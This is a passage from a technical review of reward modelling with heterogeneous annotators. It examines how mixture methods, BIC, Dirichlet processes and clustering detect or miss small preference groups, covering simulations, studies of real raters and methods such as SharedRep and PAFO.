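The second simulation is harder because each person makes only one choice. Chidambaram and colleagues defined three personalities by different weights on five traits, such as openness and extraversion, and had simulated people with these personalities choose between phrases that express the traits. Two of the personalities have exactly opposite preferences, and each makes up 30 percent of the population. The third makes up the remaining 40 percent.

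One two-way choice per person can't reveal the opposing groups, as explained earlier, so Chidambaram and colleagues also tried choices among three phrases. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | First personality, 30% | Its opposite, 30% | Third personality, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
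| True labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Offering three options helped the opposing groups, as the theory predicts. But EM closed only about a quarter of the gap between the single model and the models trained with true labels, and the largest group lost 3 points. Chidambaram and colleagues say this version of EM did best on both accuracy and reward margins, although the single model was more accurate for the third personality.

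The theory covers only the distribution of preferences in the population. A single choice is weak evidence of which group a person belongs to, so EM trains each model on a mixture of people from different groups.

The regret results also show a possible drawback of setting K too high. There are three personalities but four components, so at least one component has no personality of its own. The single model had regrets of 0, 4.14, 0 and 1.46 for the four components. Combining the fitted models with a rule that targets the worst regret lowered the second to 3.44 but raised the fourth to 1.74, while the other two stayed at 0.

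The worst regret fell by 17 percent, but the fourth component did somewhat worse. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the second component represents a real personality, but if that component is redundant, the rule has made the chatbot worse for others to help a group that doesn't exist. The published results don't show whether the second component is real or redundant.

### A minority that disappears

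Chhan and colleagues show that a method can correctly find a minority and later lose it, even when nobody's preferences change. Besides their crowds of up to 15, they simulated 150 users who judged pairs of movements by a hopping robot. Of these users, 110 wanted the robot to move forward quickly and 40 wanted it to jump high.

The method fits normal distributions to the 150 users' agreement weights and chooses the number of distributions with BIC. It does not fit a mixture of reward functions.

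After 25,000 steps of robot training, selection by BIC gave two groups, which closely matched the planted ones. Chhan and colleagues then combined the choices within each inferred group. The resulting labels disagreed with the minority's true preferences on about 1 percent of pairs and with the majority's on none. After 100,000 steps, selection by BIC gave only one group.

By then the robot had learned both tasks. Movements that took it farther forward also tended to take it higher, so the two groups usually chose the same movement. In the earlier round, the two goals had conflicted slightly.

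Suppose every user makes a mistake on a quarter of the pairs. If the two goals favor the same movement in 45 percent of pairs, a minority member's expected weight is about −0.16 times a majority member's. If they do so in 95 percent of pairs, the ratio is 0.95, and 100 pairs are too few to separate the groups reliably.

The calculation also shows why careless users could be hard to distinguish from the minority, since their expected weight of zero is close to the minority's −0.16. Chhan and colleagues mostly simulated crowds with error rates between 15 and 40 percent, so few of their users chose almost at random. With more such users, the method might have put them in the same cluster as the minority.

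On the other hand, using one number per person reduces the BIC penalty for an extra group. A second normal distribution adds three parameters, so the penalty is $\tfrac32 \ln 150 = 7.5$ nats, compared with 280 nats for C's 80-feature component in the earlier calculation. But two minorities can have the same weight even if they disagree with the majority for different reasons.

The robot learned both tasks because Chhan and colleagues trained it on an equally weighted average of the two goals. Training on the crowd's pooled choices would have favored the 110 users who wanted speed, so the test doesn't show that ordinary training would have satisfied the minority.

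The result matters for chatbot developers who collect comparisons only between outputs of their latest model. If that model already suits a minority, the minority may be undetectable in the new data. A developer who then trains on those data with one component could make the chatbot worse for that minority without BIC indicating a problem.

### Counting groups in simulated rankings

Zuccato and colleagues repeated their simulation many times, which makes it the best of these tests for judging how reliably a rule finds the right number of groups. They simulated 100 people ranking 30 items, in groups of 50, 25 and 25. In one version, each person revealed about eight favorites in order. In the other, each person compared about 30 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random.

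The experiments used 30 generated datasets for each version to compare a Dirichlet process with the elbow rule, which was applied to mixtures of two to six components.

| Data from each person | Dirichlet process correct | Elbow rule correct | Elbow rule wrong | No clear elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 favorites | 28 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| About 30 pairs | 26 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The Dirichlet process's advantage over the elbow rule is too large to be chance. With pairwise data, only the Dirichlet process found the correct number of groups in 18 datasets, and only the elbow rule did in 2. But the elbow rule is a weak baseline, since it gave no clear number in a quarter of all datasets. The simulation did not include BIC, AIC or held-out likelihood.

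Not knowing K barely affected accuracy when the Dirichlet process found the right number of groups. On those datasets, Zuccato and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to compare its groupings with those of a mixture whose K was fixed at three. The index is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random division. With pairwise data, the average was 0.792 for the Dirichlet process and 0.791 for the fixed mixture. With favorites, the averages were 0.853 and 0.850.

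This kind of index depends little on whether a very small group is recovered, because it counts pairs of people and most pairs involve only large groups. In the running example, a division that recovers A perfectly but puts all 50 members of C with B has an adjusted Rand index of 0.93, which is higher than both averages above.

The planted groups are also quite distinct. On average, an item's position in the largest group's shared ranking differs by 15 places from its position in either of the other groups' rankings. The two smaller groups' rankings differ from each other by an average of about 7.5 places, so merging these two groups would be the most natural mistake.

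The choices are also unusually consistent. People in the same group differ from one another, but each simulated person has a fixed ranking and answers every pair according to it. Someone who prefers one item to a second and the second to a third therefore always prefers the first to the third.

Zuccato and colleagues also describe one dataset with a smaller group. Its 200 people, in groups of 98, 37, 36 and 29, each rank all 20 items. The Dirichlet process found four clusters, of 98, 41, 31 and 30 people, and only occasionally misplaced someone.

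The sampler first settled on two clusters that each held about half the people. Two more clusters appeared later, and the result was stable after about 25,000 passes. Anyone who stopped the sampler early would have concluded there were only two groups.

This result is encouraging for a group of 14.5 percent, but it comes from a single, very rich dataset. A complete ranking of 20 items contains the answers to 190 pairwise comparisons. Zuccato and colleagues also gave the smallest group the highest precision, so its members were the most alike.

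### When more components predict worse

Aouad and colleagues instead wanted to estimate the population's average reward. They started from "digital twins", profiles of real people based on interviews with about 500 questions each. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each of 200 profiles and used it to estimate how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another. They then fitted a linear reward with 2,880 features to each person's estimated probabilities.

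They drew 4,000 simulated annotators from these 200 people, with repeats, and gave each one five comparisons. They fitted the EM method of Chakraborty and colleagues with K = 2, 3 and 5 components. Two components gave a better estimate of the average reward than one, but three and five gave worse estimates than two.

Aouad and colleagues suggest that smaller segments made the estimates noisier, or that EM stopped at poor solutions. The first explanation is very plausible, because the 20,000 comparisons provide about seven per reward parameter when K = 1 but only 1.4 per parameter in each component when K = 5.

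The comparisons also gave EM very little information about who belonged together. On a typical pair, two people's probabilities of choosing the first answer differed by about 10 percentage points. When the probabilities are near 50 percent, that difference gives about 0.02 nats of evidence per comparison, or 0.1 nats from five. In the running example, each member of C gives 10 nats. With so little evidence, EM couldn't place people reliably even with the correct reward functions.

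The true population had 200 different reward functions, and the best K for estimating their average depended on the amount of data. K = 2, the best of the tested values, is therefore not an estimate of the number of preference types. Because the test measured only the average, the results don't show whether K = 2 was better or worse for people with unusual preferences.

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting a single reward instead of a mixture. Their sign estimator chooses the reward by counting how often it predicts the annotator's choice, with no extra penalty for confident mistakes. With 200,000 comparisons, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from about 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the true average's choices from about 13 to 8 percent. It also did better than every mixture they tried.

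In theory, this works if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, because the majority's choice on each pair then also has the higher average reward. A small group with strong preferences on one side breaks that symmetry.

Aouad and colleagues use such a case to criticize ordinary reward models. If 70 percent of people gain 1 unit of reward from a response and 30 percent lose 3, the average is −0.2, but the response still wins 53 percent of choices against an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The sign estimator gets this case wrong too, because it also follows the majority of choices. It can improve estimates of average preferences in a fairly symmetric population, but it can't protect a minority from a majority that cares less.

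### A test with 5 percent

A group of 5 percent would be much harder to find than the planted groups in these experiments. In the ranking simulation by Zuccato and colleagues, it would have only five members. Their success with groups of 25 gives little reason to expect that a Dirichlet process would find a group of five.

The prior shows how much harder this would be. With their concentration parameter of 0.025, the penalty for separating two groups of 25 that share a component is 39 nats. Learning a new shared ranking of 30 items adds a penalty of at most $\ln(30!) = 75$ nats, so each member of the new component must improve the fit by up to 4.5 nats. If a group of five shares a component with 25 others, the penalties are 17 and at most 75 nats, so each of the five must improve the fit by up to 18 nats.

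The actual penalties would be lower, because with 30 comparisons per person, many rankings fit almost equally well. But the small group would still have to offset most of the same penalty with a fifth as many people.

The minimum size calculated earlier for C was 15 members under AIC, 42 under BIC when $n$ counts annotators, and 62 under BIC when $n$ counts comparisons. These sizes give more specific predictions that a simulation could test. If researchers planted groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 in a population of 1,000, AIC should miss only the group of 10. BIC should miss the groups of 10 and 20 when $n$ counts annotators, and also the group of 50 when $n$ counts comparisons.

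Such a simulation should run EM both from random starting points and from the true groups. If BIC is better without C's component even when EM starts from the true groups, the penalty is too high or the data are too weak. If BIC is better with the component, but only when EM starts from the true groups, the problem is the starting point. The experiments above don't separate these causes, which need different fixes.

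Each group size would also need many datasets. The Dirichlet process's 26 correct results out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate from about 70 to 95 percent. Repeating the experiment takes little compute with linear rewards but a lot with language models. One tuning run took Chidambaram and colleagues about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. If each of four components requires a run in each of five EM rounds, one dataset takes five hours and 30 datasets take 150 hours.

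The results should include the share of C's members in C's component, the share of that component's members who belong to C, and the accuracy of predictions of new choices by C's members.

### The limits of simulated annotators

Even a well-designed simulation can't show that real annotators form discrete groups, because the researcher builds the groups into the data. In the country simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, all the simulated Mexicans have the same answer probabilities, so an extra component has no real differences among them to fit.

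The researcher also decides how much the groups' preferences differ. Several planted groups have opposite or nearly unrelated preferences, which makes them easier to distinguish than people who mostly agree. The digital twins of Aouad and colleagues differed much less, but they don't show how much real people differ either. Aouad and colleagues say that their set of chatbot answers limited the disagreement they could observe, so they ran further tests with artificially increased disagreement.

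Simulated annotators also usually make independent errors, whereas real ones can share errors that look like a preference type, for example if they get tired during the same part of a task. Language models that play annotators may be easier to cluster than people because they can follow a preference prompt very consistently, while a person's priorities can change with the question.

Failures in simulations are more informative than successes. If a method misses a distinct group whose members all share the same reward, it will probably also miss a similar group of real people with the same amount of data. A method that finds the planted group may still fail when preferences overlap and people are inconsistent.

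Digital twins bring simulations somewhat closer to real people, but they still depend on a language model's guesses. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier work found that language models could predict an interviewee's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88 percent accuracy. In this experiment, GPT-4o-mini had a different task, which was to choose between two chatbot answers on the interviewees' behalf.

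## Studies of real raters

Nobody knows the true number of preference types among real raters, but researchers can check whether different rules give the same K, whether extra components improve predictions, and whether the same groups reappear in new samples. None of the studies below does all three, and most concern films, food or public policy rather than AI outputs.

### Film ratings

Zuccato and colleagues applied their Dirichlet-process model to MovieLens, a public database in which 6,040 people rated films from one to five stars. They took the 200 most-rated films, drew 300 people at random, and kept the 50 films whose ratings were most informative. They then removed people whose ratings were too uniform to give usable comparisons, leaving 206 people. They treated a person as preferring one film to another if the person gave it more stars.

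These steps already limit which groups the model can find. If people differ from the majority only in their taste for obscure films, their ratings of 50 popular films won't distinguish them from it.

An elbow plot for mixtures of 1 to 15 components could support 2, 6 or 8. The Dirichlet-process model favored two components much more clearly, with a posterior probability of about 98 percent. But Zuccato and colleagues had fixed the concentration parameter at 0.007. With 206 people, the resulting prior has an expected 1.04 components and makes three components 50 times less likely than two.

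Raising the parameter from 0.007 to 1 would multiply the odds of three components against two by 143 with the same data. If the remaining 2 percent of the probability was all on three components, three would then be almost three times as likely as two. The 98 percent probability of two components is therefore partly a result of the setting, although the third component might contain only one or two people, since Dirichlet processes tend to produce such clusters.

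The model's estimate of the number of groups was also much more certain than its assignment of people to them. Zuccato and colleagues looked for the best single division using the same approximate variation of information as in their simulations, but this didn't produce a meaningful division into two groups. This can easily happen when memberships are uncertain. With two equal groups, the approximation rates one big cluster as better than the correct two unless people are in their own group in at least 82 percent of the sampler's passes, assuming they move between groups independently.

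They therefore tried two other methods on the co-clustering matrix. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, and partitioning around medoids builds each cluster around a typical member. Both suggested two clusters, and their groupings differed for only 8 of the 206 people. Their agreement is modest evidence, because both methods started from the same matrix.

The hierarchical version has clusters of 124 and 82 people, with average ages of 32.1 and 26.0. About 30 percent of the first cluster are women, compared with 12 percent of the second. The model didn't use age or gender, and the gender gap is about three standard errors, so the split probably reflects a real difference in taste. But the same gaps would appear if taste changed gradually with age and the model split that range in two.

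Zuccato and colleagues tested predictions by hiding one preference per person before fitting the models. The two-component mixture and the Dirichlet-process model both gave the hidden preference an average probability of 0.68, with medians of 0.70 and 0.71. The similar results are unsurprising, since the Dirichlet-process model nearly always had two components as well.

Because the comparison doesn't include mixtures of one, six or eight components, it can't show that two components predict best, or that clustering helps at all. The models also use each person's own remaining ratings, which can partly make up for a wrong cluster. The average of 0.68, like an average held-out likelihood, would barely change if an extra component helped only a small group.

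A group of 10 raters, about 5 percent of this sample, would have had little chance of getting its own component. The prior penalty for separating it from the larger cluster is about 40 nats, and learning a new shared ranking of 50 films can add up to 148 more. Finding no small cluster is therefore weak evidence that no small group exists.

### Larger samples

Vitelli and colleagues had earlier fitted ordinary mixtures to a much larger part of the same database, covering 6,004 people and 200 films. Their elbow plot suggested 5 or 11 clusters. To choose between them, they also hid one preference per person. The median probability of the hidden preference was 0.82 with 5 clusters and 0.80 with 11. They took the lower value as a sign of slight overfitting with 11 clusters.

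The smallest of the five clusters had a mixing weight of 14.5 percent, or about 870 people. A random sample of 206 would contain about 30 of them. The two analyses may therefore differ because one had more data, although they also used different films and different rules for choosing K.

A median is also a poor measure of how well a model protects small groups, since it doesn't change however badly the model predicts the worst-predicted 40 percent of people. The 11-cluster model could have predicted some minorities better and still have had the lower median.

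Vitelli and colleagues also analyzed complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people in Japan. They found an elbow at six clusters, and most people clearly belonged to one of them. For each cluster, they suggested a match from an earlier analysis by Lu and Boutilier, but two of the six have the same match.

The reported mixing weights range from 10.7 to 27.8 percent, but the smallest clusters are probably smaller than reported. The prior favored equal sizes, which had the same effect as adding 833 imaginary people to each cluster. Without these additions, the shares would be about 5 to 39 percent.

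The smallest sushi cluster is the closest real counterpart to group C in the running example. Its members typically rank sea urchin first and sea eel last, a pattern no other cluster shares. But it has about 240 people, and a complete ranking of ten items contains 45 comparisons, so the cluster supplies over 10,000 comparisons, compared with 2,500 from C. The prior also made it easier to assign people to this cluster, and some of them may belong in other clusters.

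### A job-matching survey

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 people in the US to make 20 choices each between hypothetical AI models for job matching. For each choice, they saw ten applicants' race, expertise and actual hiring results, along with two models' predictions, which differed for only two applicants.

Yokota and Nakao used each person's choices to fit a weight for each of seven metrics, describing how much the person values it. Four of the metrics measure performance, including precision, the share of predicted hires who were actually hired, and specificity, the share of rejected applicants whom the model also predicted would be rejected.

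The other three measure fairness. Disparate impact compares how often the model predicts a hire for Black and White applicants, and equal opportunity makes the same comparison among applicants who were actually hired. The third, which Yokota and Nakao call counterfactual fairness, measures how many applicants are both highly skilled and predicted to be hired.

They grouped the 837 sets of weights with K-means and used the elbow rule to choose five clusters.

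| Cluster | Members | Share | Main preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | 45.0% | for specificity, against precision |
| B | 368 | 44.0% | for precision, against specificity |
| C | 41 | 4.9% | for equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, against disparate impact |
| D | 29 | 3.5% | against equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness |
| E | 22 | 2.6% | for disparate impact and specificity, against equal opportunity |

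Clusters A and B contain 89 percent of the participants and show no clear preference on any fairness metric. The other three clusters differ on which fairness metrics matter, and one of them, D, gives negative weight to two. Yokota and Nakao's description of these three as generally concerned with fairness is therefore too simple.

With one cluster, even the main disagreement would have disappeared, since A and B are almost the same size and want opposite things. With two clusters, K-means would probably have separated A from B and divided the other 92 people between them. It would have separated E instead only if E were about three times as far from B as A is.

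If all of C had joined B, C would have made up a tenth of the combined cluster. The cluster's average would have shown only a tenth of C's preference for equal opportunity, and a developer would have had little reason to notice it.

### Careless raters

A small, distant cluster can also consist of people who didn't pay attention. Yokota and Nakao removed 263 of the job-matching survey's 1,100 respondents. Most (189) had failed an attention check, and the rest had contradicted themselves, left the survey unfinished or looked like bots.

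Some careless participants will have passed the attention check. If it caught 90 percent of them, about 21 remained, or about 47 if it caught 80 percent, and either number is enough to fill one of the small clusters. Another warning sign is that 94.8 percent of participants said they had experience developing machine-learning models, which is surprisingly high for recruits from a general crowdsourcing site.

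Twenty choices are also very few for estimating seven weights. If the metrics vary freely, someone who chooses at random has about an 8 percent chance of making choices that some set of weights fits perfectly. When that happens, the best-fitting weights are infinitely large, so the size of the estimates depends on when the software stops. Someone who chose at random can therefore look like someone with extreme preferences. Rescaling the weights would limit their size but wouldn't make their direction meaningful.

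Demographics offer a partial check on the clusters. In D, 6 of the 29 members are non-White, compared with about 3 in an average group of that size. Chance alone would produce 6 or more about 9 percent of the time. In E, 14 of the 22 members are high earners, when about 7 would be typical. That is much harder to explain by chance, even allowing for the fact that Yokota and Nakao compared eight attributes across five clusters.

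But carelessness could explain it. E's members more often reported high incomes, little education, age over 44 and a non-White background. All of these are rarer answers in the sample, and people who click at random choose rare answers too often. Gender doesn't fit this explanation, because E has slightly fewer women than the sample as a whole, while random clicking would make about half its members women.

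Careless raters can also look like a minority when fitting a mixture of reward functions. Suppose a component gives one response in each pair a probability of 0.8, and some of its members click at random. A separate component with equal rewards for all responses would fit the random clickers' choices better by 0.22 nats per comparison. Over 50 comparisons, that is 11 nats per rater, slightly more than the 10 nats that each member of C gains in the running example. Fifty careless raters would therefore justify their own component about as well as C does, unless another component already predicts even splits.

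A developer can distinguish them by asking some questions twice, with the order of the responses reversed. As in the earlier example, people who choose a response 80 percent of the time will repeat their choice more often (68 percent) than random clickers (50 percent), and people who always click on the left will never repeat theirs. Ten repeated questions reveal little about one person, but a cluster of 50 people gives 500 answers, which is enough to tell these rates apart.

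MovieLens can't be used for a similar check of whether one person's answers contradict each other, because comparisons derived from star ratings never do. When Vitelli and colleagues collected direct comparisons of beach photos from 60 people, nine gave answers that formed a circle, such as preferring one beach to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The researchers deleted these patterns because the model couldn't handle them.

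Screening can also remove a real minority. If a developer rejects people who often disagree with the majority, members of C will be rejected more often than members of A. Screening should therefore use questions whose answers don't depend on preferences.

### MiCRo on public preference data

Shen and colleagues used data about AI outputs, but their method assigns comparisons, not annotators, to components. They fit ten components to the RPR dataset and five to HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated responses separately on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned these ratings into comparisons. The components may therefore represent different qualities that the same person cares about, so we can infer little from K about the number of groups among the annotators.

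When they varied K, five components were too few for RPR, even though four of the ten in the larger fit are enough to reach that fit's top accuracy on every quality. This is probably because spare components help training find good solutions, much as extra starting points help EM. If so, the best K for training can be larger than the number of components needed afterwards.

The five components for HelpSteer2 also look more like two types than five. Three predict helpfulness with 81 to 83 percent accuracy and complexity with 71 to 73 percent. The other two are less accurate on helpfulness, at 64 to 66 percent, but reach 82 percent on complexity and also predict verbosity better.

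Shen and colleagues suggest merging components whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. This shrinks the model without reducing accuracy, but it could also absorb a small group. If C and B differ on only a fifth of prompts, their components' predictions will be highly correlated overall, and merging them would lose the part of C's reward that differs from B's. Checking the correlation separately for each topic would reduce this risk.

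### How Polis picks the number of groups

Polis is an online platform that groups people by opinion. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, many of which other participants wrote. Governments have used it for public consultations, and Anthropic used it with about 1,000 US adults to draft a founding document for language models.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes how the software forms groups. The software first reduces each person's votes to a position in two dimensions, then runs K-means for several values of K, from two up to a maximum of five in all but the smallest conversations. A smoothing rule picks which K to report. The software repeats this as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous results.

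Gelauff recomputed the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes, without the earlier results but with the same limits on K.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two numbers were the same in 70 conversations. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in 9. These differences show that K can depend on a conversation's history as well as its votes, though Gelauff doesn't claim the recomputed numbers are more correct.

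Rerunning the software from different random starting points would not have revealed this. Gelauff tried six starting points in each of 180 conversations and got identical results in 97.8 percent of cases. A method can be almost perfectly stable across starting points and still give a different K when something else changes.

K had a minimum of two, so finding two groups is not evidence that the public is divided. It also had a maximum of five, which 12 of the recomputed conversations reached, and some of these might have had more groups without the limit.

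Reducing the data to two dimensions can also hide small groups. As with spectral clustering, the strongest directions of variation mostly reflect differences between large groups. The median conversation had 332 participants, so a 5 percent minority would be about 17 people. If they differ from everyone else in a third direction, K-means cannot detect that difference at any value of K.

### Stability under resampling

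When the true groups are unknown, the main check is whether the fitted groups reappear in resampled data. In a bootstrap test, a developer randomly draws annotators from the original list, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then refits the mixture. The developer matches the new groups to the old ones, measures how much they overlap, and repeats the process many times.

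*Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) reports a stability check on clusters from a city budget survey in Austin, Texas. The researchers tried two, three and four clusters and chose three, which they felt gave the clearest picture. With three, the cluster centers stayed similar under resampling. With two, the centers for 2020 were less certain, and with four, the centers were less well separated. Stability and ease of interpretation both favored three clusters here, but they could favor different numbers in other data.

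Another check is to follow the same people as K rises. In *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019), one of two groups divided when the researchers moved to three, and the resulting groups were Trump supporters, Clinton supporters and people who supported neither. With four groups, many people from different groups ended up together, so the researchers chose three. In the running example, the equivalent evidence for C would be 50 people who leave B's component together when K goes from two to three and stay together at four.

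Like the adjusted Rand index, an overall stability score can stay high even when a small group is lost. One way to score a cluster is to find its best match in the new fit and divide the number of annotators in both clusters by the number in at least one. If the new fit merges C into B's component, A scores 1, B scores $350/400 = 0.875$ and C scores $50/400 = 0.125$. The average over all annotators is still 0.91. A developer who wants to protect small groups therefore needs to report each cluster's score separately.

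Resampling can also make a real minority look unstable. With a random half of the annotators in the running example, the gain from giving C its own component falls from 349 to about 175 nats, but BIC's penalty only falls from 280 to 252. BIC would then merge C with B in most half-samples, although it keeps them apart in the full data. Bootstrap samples keep the full size, but about a tenth of them contain fewer than 42 members of C, the minimum that BIC requires. Fixing K during the test avoids this problem, because the test then checks the groups and not the penalty.

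The bootstrap can also create false small clusters. In a sample of 1,000, about 80 people appear three or more times. Each person's copies agree perfectly, so a flexible model may treat them as a small, very consistent group. Drawing half of the annotators without repeats avoids the copies but leaves less data, so it is worth trying both methods.

A cluster that survives every resample, like one that persists through a sampler's passes, may still not be a preference type. For example, cutting a continuous range of opinions in the middle can produce very stable halves. Collecting new comparisons from the same people is a stronger test. If C's members still agree with each other and differ from B on new prompts and responses, carelessness and chance become much less likely explanations.

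## Tests of methods meant to protect small groups

A small group may have too few comparisons to train its own reward, too little weight in the training loss, or no component at all because nobody knows the group exists. Most tested remedies address the lack of data or weight. They need labels that give each annotator's group, so they can only protect groups that someone has already named. In the running example, such a method could improve the reward for C only after the developer had identified C's 50 members.

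### Sharing features between groups

The MaxMin method of Chakraborty and colleagues trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this works poorly for small groups. In a test with film reviews, the minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority's share reached about 20 percent.

Their alternative assumes that groups have some preferences in common. The reward for group $u$ is

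$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u,$$

where $\phi$ lists features of the response and each column of the matrix $B$ is a trait, such as a taste for short answers. The weights $w_u$ set how much the group values each trait, and they add up to one. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate $B$, while only the group's own comparisons determine $w_u$.

Suppose the running example has 80 features and three traits. A separate reward for C would have 80 parameters, all estimated from C's 2,500 comparisons. With shared traits, C has only two free parameters of its own. But if one of the traits matters only to C, the choices of A and B contain no information about it, and all 80 of that trait's parameters must still be estimated from C's comparisons.

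Mukherjee and colleagues state a stronger result, that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be true in general, because it would give the same guarantee to a group with no comparisons. The proof moves one group's error outside a sum over all groups, as if every group had the same error.

The experiments used two simulated groups with known labels. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the school mathematics test, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the final model's responses suited the minority.

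| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

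In the film-review test, sharing traits helped most when the minority was smallest. With a 1 percent minority, it closed 44 percent of the gap between MaxMin and a model trained with the true rewards. In the mathematics test, it helped most with a 5 percent minority and did worse than MaxMin with minorities of 15 and 20 percent.

The mathematics scores are also erratic. With shared traits, the minority's score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share of the data rose from 1 to 20 percent, although more data should have raised it. The published margins of error are about 0.002, so they probably leave out most of the variation between training runs.

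Improving the minority's score sometimes lowered the majority's. In a third test, the majority mostly wanted a chatbot to be harmless, and a 1 percent minority wanted it only to be helpful. Sharing traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. In the film-review test, however, the majority's average score rose at every minority share tested.

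The developer must also choose the number of traits. For film reviews, 32 traits gave the minority its highest scores, but Mukherjee and colleagues used two because two gave a better balance between the groups.

### Training a specialist and copying it

Another way to help a small group is to start from a model that has already learned from everyone. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, do this in three steps:

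1. Train a reward model on everyone's comparisons. The model learns a vector of numbers for each user and also sees examples of the user's past choices.
2. Continue training a copy on the minority's comparisons, which produces a specialist.
3. Train a final model to reproduce the specialist's predictions for minority users and the original model's predictions for everyone else, while still fitting the actual choices.

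The last step is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. It gives the most weight to comparisons where the final model's probability for the chosen response is furthest below the specialist's. If the specialist gives that response a probability of 0.8, a comparison where the final model gives it 0.5 has six times as much influence as one where the final model gives it 0.75.

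Zhao and colleagues' method needs group labels only during training, because the final model relies on the user's vector and past choices. They tested the method on two simulated populations. In the first, each of 500 users preferred one of five writing styles. Sixty percent preferred an academic style, 25 percent preferred a business style, and 5 percent preferred each of three rare styles. The second population had 100 users, almost all of whom followed one of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15 users whose preferences the others shared least. Each user made 20 training choices.

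The table gives accuracy in percent. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are three ways of representing each user by a vector instead of a type.

| Method | Rare styles | Common styles | 15 minority users | 85 other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 31.5 | 78.8 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| VPL | 30.9 | 77.2 | 50.3 | 86.7 |
| GPO | 33.7 | 78.2 | 34.0 | 88.8 |
| P-RLHF | 69.7 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| Extra weight for the minority | 72.7 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
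| Specialist alone | 82.7 | 49.4 | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

The single reward's low score on rare styles is close to what we should expect. Each comparison sets a user's favorite style against one of the other four, chosen at random. For users who prefer a rare style, a reward that ranks the academic style first, the business style second and the rest equally would get two of the four matchups wrong and be right half the time on the other two, for an accuracy of 25 percent.

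Most of the improvement over the single reward comes from P-RLHF's user vectors, which PAFO builds on. PAFO adds about 5 points for the minority in each population without lowering accuracy for the majority. The specialist alone was much better for the minority, but its accuracy on the common styles fell by 29 points. PAFO keeps only about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority.

Some of the differences are very small. PAFO's lead over extra weighting is five of the 300 test comparisons from the 15 minority users. For the rare styles, the lead is 26 of 1,500 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report the three rare styles together, so one of them could have done much worse than the others.

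The method Zhao and colleagues used to find the 15 minority users wouldn't work directly with real raters. They used the reward functions that generated the data to calculate how many of the other simulated users would agree with each choice. With real raters, a developer would have to estimate this from the recorded choices, which is difficult if people judge different pairs.

### Training only on disagreements

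People in a minority agree with everyone else on many comparisons. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tried to focus training on the comparisons where the minority disagrees. They used PRISM, a dataset in which real people from many countries rated chatbot responses, and trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile and Mexico.

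Their method begins with an existing "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data. It keeps a comparison only if the global model gives the response that the person chose a probability below a threshold, initially 0.5. It then reduces the weight of the strongest disagreements. If the global model gives the chosen response a probability $p$ below one half, the basic version of the weight is

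$$W = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and otherwise the weight is one. A choice with $p = 0.4$ therefore has a weight of 0.67, while one with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.11.

Oh and colleagues reduce these weights because a strong disagreement may be a mistake or an extreme opinion. But the same rule could remove what makes a small group distinctive. If the global model matches A's preferences, and C's members usually choose responses that the model gives a probability of 0.1, those choices will count only a ninth as much as an ordinary comparison.

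The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries. "Disagreements" are test comparisons where a person's choice contradicted the global model's, so the global model scores zero on them. All results are for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Training | All comparisons | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6 | 0 |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1 | 27.4 |
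| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Filtering alone lowered overall accuracy by 15 points compared with training on all the data. The figures imply that the resulting model correctly predicted about 35 percent of the choices on which people agreed with the global model. This makes sense because all the remaining comparisons contradict the global model, and the easiest way to fit them is to reverse its rankings.

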